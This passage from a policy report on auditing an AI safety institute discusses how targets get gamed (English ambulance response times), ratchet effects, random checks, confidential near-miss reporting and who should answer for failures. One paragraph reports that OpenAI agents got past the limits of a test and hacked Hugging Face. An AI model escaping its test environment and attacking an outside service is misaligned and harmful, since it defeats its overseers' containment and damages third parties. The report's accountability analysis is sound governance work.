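Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the best-known British case of distortion in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). In the early 2000s the English health service set strict targets, and hospital managers who missed them could lose their jobs. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded many arrivals just within eight minutes and very few just after. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected"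 some response times to bring them under the limit. The services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share varied from less than 10% of emergency calls in some places to more than 50% in others.

Some organisations met their targets without altering records. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and a doctor there reported that at least 25 patients had lost vision as a result. An AI institute could unintentionally make the same mistake if ministers reward it for testing new models, because it would have less time to retest old fixes.

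Bevan and Hood also discuss a ratchet effect. If this year's result becomes the basis for next year's target, managers have a reason to limit this year's result. An institute that had found 60 weaknesses by December, and feared a target of 70 for the following year, might delay a few reports until January. A developer would then go on selling a flawed model for a few more weeks.

The health targets probably did some good as well. In a 2008 paper, Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime, and found that long waits for hospital treatment fell more in England. Institutes should still be measured, because ministers and their officials will quote numbers with or without an auditor, and an auditor can at least make them quote better ones. In February 2026, for example, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, credited the institute with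 finding a "large number" of weaknesses that developers had addressed before release.

| Target | How staff could meet it without making anyone safer | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Count minor updates, or run very short tests | The auditor's own list of major releases, with hours of testing on each |
| Weaknesses found | Report one flaw as five, or search where flaws are easy to find | Outside experts' ratings of a random sample |
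| Share of weaknesses fixed | Report only the flaws a developer will happily fix | Findings that testers made but never reported |
| Reports published | Split one study into three, or publish only harmless results | A list of unpublished results, with reasons |
| Days taken to tell the developer | Start the clock late | Dates in the test logs |

### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is to use several measures that are hard to game at the same time. For example, an institute that splits each flaw into five will report more flaws, but their average severity will fall. The number of measures should be limited, because collecting them takes work. The Cabinet Office planned 326 measures for its cyber security programme and struggled to collect them. An institute with a little over 100 technical staff could manage perhaps a dozen.

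Random checks help because staff can't prepare for them. If 10% of the entries in a large register were false, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false entry. Bevan and Hood also recommended making checks less predictable. The auditor could announce that it will examine three of the dozen figures each year, without saying in advance which ones.

Reports should include some judgement as well as the numbers. Each year, two or three outside experts could read a few complete test files and write a page on whether the institute was working on the right dangers. Their opinion would be open to argument, but staff would find it hard to game. The experts could also give some credit to an institute that spent a year on an important danger and found no weaknesses.

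Separating learning from blame is also important. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An institute could set up a similar system for near misses in its tests. Auditors would see the number of reports and the types of problem but not the names, and anyone who hid a serious incident would get no protection.

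### Who must answer for what

Misplaced blame also distorts an institute's work. If MPs hold the testers responsible for every dangerous model, the testers will learn to report only problems they expect somebody to fix. In April 2026, Narayan described the UK institute's role as building an evidence base about risks to inform government decisions. The institute should answer for the quality of that evidence and for getting it promptly to people who can use it, but not for what those people then do.

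| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| A test missed something that competent testers would have found | The institute's director |
| The institute found a serious weakness and kept quiet or reported it late | The director, unless ministers ordered the silence |
| The institute's own test put outsiders at risk | The director, and the accounting officer for oversight |
| A developer knew of the weakness and launched the model anyway | The developer |
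| Ministers knew that the developer had not acted, and did nothing | The responsible minister |
| The institute lacked the money or legal power to do its job, and had told ministers | The responsible minister |

An auditor who finds that an institute has published little about its access to models should ask who decided that. In January 2026 an MP asked which developers had given the UK institute early access to their latest models, and Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that later that year a Cabinet Office spokesperson, responding to a warning about AI catastrophe, volunteered that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The government apparently chooses when to comment on tests.

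Ministers also decide whether voluntary cooperation is enough. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister's answer stressed the institute's scientific research, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. A year later, according to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, senior officials admitted to MPs that the government had still not decided how or when it would act, which the institute's staff can't fairly be blamed for.

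Some MPs are already putting these questions to the minister responsible. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI has to explain how they got out, but it is the minister, Narayan, who has to explain whether the rules should change. Chi Onwurah MP wrote to him about the incident in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

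The NAO can establish that a minister received a warning on a certain date and record what happened next, but it can't audit a developer or rule on the minister's policy. MPs can then call the minister to a subject committee and ask the developer to send someone too.

Auditors could follow up an institute's warnings more easily if every serious warning required a written answer. Coroners in England and Wales can't force an organisation to act to prevent future deaths, but they can send a report to one that could, and it must reply within 56 days. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't enforce its recommendations either, but the transportation secretary must answer them within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An AI institute could have a similar arrangement with its minister, with a shorter deadline because models change quickly. Some organisations never answer the coroner,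 so the auditor should publish the number of warnings that ministers left unanswered.
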